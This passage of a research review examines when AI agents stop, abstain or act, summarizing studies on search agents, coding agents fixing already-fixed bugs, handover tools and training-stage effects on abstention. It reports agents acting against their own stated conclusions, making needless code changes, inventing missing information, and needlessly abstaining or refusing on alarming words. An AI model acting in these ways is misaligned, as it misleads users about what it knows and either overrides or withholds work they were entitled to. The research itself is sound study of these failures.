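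Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, compared how agents judged search results with what they did next. They limited agents to eight actions and gave them a search tool that returned text from unrelated questions. The seven agents whose judgments they recorded called these results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven each stopped searching and answered on at most 7 percent of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 1 of 284 questions, although it got 114 right when the software made it answer at that point.

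Stating the rule in the prompt helped only partly, but enforcing it in software made every model succeed more often when the tool was broken. Of the agents tested, only Claude Sonnet 5 partly stopped in response to the evidence without being told to. Stopping a search and answering from memory differs from declining a task, but both require the agent to act on what it has already concluded.

Some agents say they should stop and then act anyway. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) describes a test in which a user repeatedly asks for changes to a program. In one set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 edited the code in 71.7 percent of the turns in which it said no more edits were needed. Some of these edits may be reasonable, since a person might also give in to a user who keeps asking. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds a similar pattern in models that write out their reasoning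 before answering. These models internally register when a problem can't be solved but often don't say so.

One response is to put the decision to stop outside the model. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a check before each tool call. It blocks the call if a specific requirement is missing, such as an input or an authorization, and the agent then asks the user, runs a limited check or hands the task over. Unlike a refusal, this lets the task continue once the requirement is met. *Designing for Doubt* and a study by Luo, Wen and Wang both appeared at about the same time as AgentAbstain. Luo and colleagues altered existing tests of online shopping, command-line work and question answering so that some tasks became impossible, and reported that agents often failed to recognize that they should stop.

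### Bugs that someone has already fixed

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 real reports of bugs that were already fixed, so the right response was to leave the code as it was. The agents could add tests or comments, but any other change to the code counted as a failure. The five models made needless changes in 35 to 65 percent of cases, even when the record of past edits showed the fix.

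The wording of the request had a large effect. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

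With the last two instructions, Claude recognized that the bug was gone in 79.5 and 81.0 percent of cases, but it was much more likely to leave the code alone when the instruction presented that as an acceptable result. Having GPT-5.4 mini reason for longer made no significant difference. These results suggest that the agents often knew enough to abstain but treated changing the code as the goal.

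### What needless abstention costs

The instruction that worked best on already fixed bugs was to fix the bug or report that it was gone, but it did harm when the earlier fix was wrong. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this on 150 bugs that a weaker model had tried and failed to repair. Given only the bug report, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code alone in 70.7 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3 percent. With the instruction, these rates rose to 81.3 and 93.6 percent. A user who trusted these agents would close the report while the bug was still there. On bugs that nobody had tried to fix, the instruction did not noticeably reduce successful repairs.

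The tool for handing problems to a person had a similar drawback. In ten runs, an agent gave up on a fault that would have cleared after two failed attempts, and submitted no repair. GPT-5.6 Terra accounted for nine of these runs, and its success rate in repairing temporary faults fell from 70.1 to 63.7 percent. Even a justified handover can leave the user with extra work. Another language model judged 26 percent of the handover messages incomplete, usually because the agent hadn't explained what it had already done or checked.

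The harm from needless abstention depends on how often abstaining is right. When Luo and colleagues added an instruction about abstaining to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt, it correctly declined four more of the 60 impossible tasks but completed three fewer of the 60 possible ones. At those rates, if one task in ten were impossible, the instruction would lead to about 7 more correct refusals and 45 fewer completed tasks per 1,000. It would then be worthwhile only if wrongly attempting an impossible task were nearly seven times as bad as failing a possible one.

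Differences of three or four tasks could be due to chance. But the revised harness raised Luna's correct refusals from 61.7 to 83.3 percent and its completed tasks from 68.3 to 76.7 percent, so more restraint doesn't have to make an agent less useful. Refusing because of an alarming word, by contrast, denies the user an answer without preventing any harm.

### The same model before and after fine-tuning

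All of these agent tests used finished models, most of which had probably learned from preferences and rewards as well as demonstrations. The clearest comparison of training stages comes from question answering. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. In one, a user asks how much medicine to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones from the same family.

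The researchers also tested Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers published a version from each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning of a model trained on general text increased correct abstention in most categories, but sharply reduced it on questions like the one about the dog, where the context lacked a necessary detail. After preference training, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made abstention worse.

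Cloning thus had effects in both directions within one model. These effects are hard to interpret, however, because the starting model had only learned to continue text. Such a model may ramble without answering, and a judge could mistake this for abstention.

A second comparison avoids that problem by starting with models that could already follow instructions. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 are existing models that their developers fine-tuned on solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, so both are clones of its written reasoning. On average, they abstained correctly 24 percent less often than the models they started from. They often invented the missing information, or expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer.

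This is good evidence that fine-tuning on demonstrations can reduce restraint, but it doesn't show that cloning failed to copy the expert's restraint. Kirichenko and colleagues didn't test DeepSeek R1 itself, which may have had the same fault, and the demonstrations may have contained few unanswerable problems. In the tool-calling experiments, whether fine-tuning made models more or less likely to abstain also depended on the examples.

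### Separating imitation from rewards

Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that agents make needless edits because their reinforcement learning consists mostly of tasks that require a change. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea with math problems. Models rewarded only for their final answers made more and more needless tool calls during training. Also rewarding efficiency cut tool use by 66.7 percent in a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7 percent in a 32-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy. A needless calculation is much less serious than an unauthorized payment, but the experiment shows that changing the reward alone can change how readily a model acts.

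Imitation could produce the same bias, because a clone trained only on successful repairs also learns that every task ends in a change. If a finished agent edits working code, we can't tell from that behavior alone which stage of training taught it to do so.

Separating the causes would require the expert's score on matched pairs and the model's score after each stage of training. Suppose the expert gets 90 percent of pairs right, and the clone gets 65 percent right before reinforcement learning and 50 percent after. Then 25 points were lost in cloning and 15 in reinforcement learning. If the expert also got only 65 percent right, the clone could have copied it perfectly, and the remedy would be better demonstrations.

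The experiment would need controls. The harness should stay the same, since changing it alone raised Claude Opus 5's pair score by 23 points. One copy of the clone should get more demonstrations instead of rewards, to test whether any further training reduces abstention. Two other copies should get the same kind of reward, one on tasks that always require action and the other on a mix that includes tasks it should decline. If only the first of these two lost restraint, the cause would be the choice of tasks, not reinforcement learning itself. The search agent trained with AWA-RL suggests that rewarding justified refusals can also add restraint.
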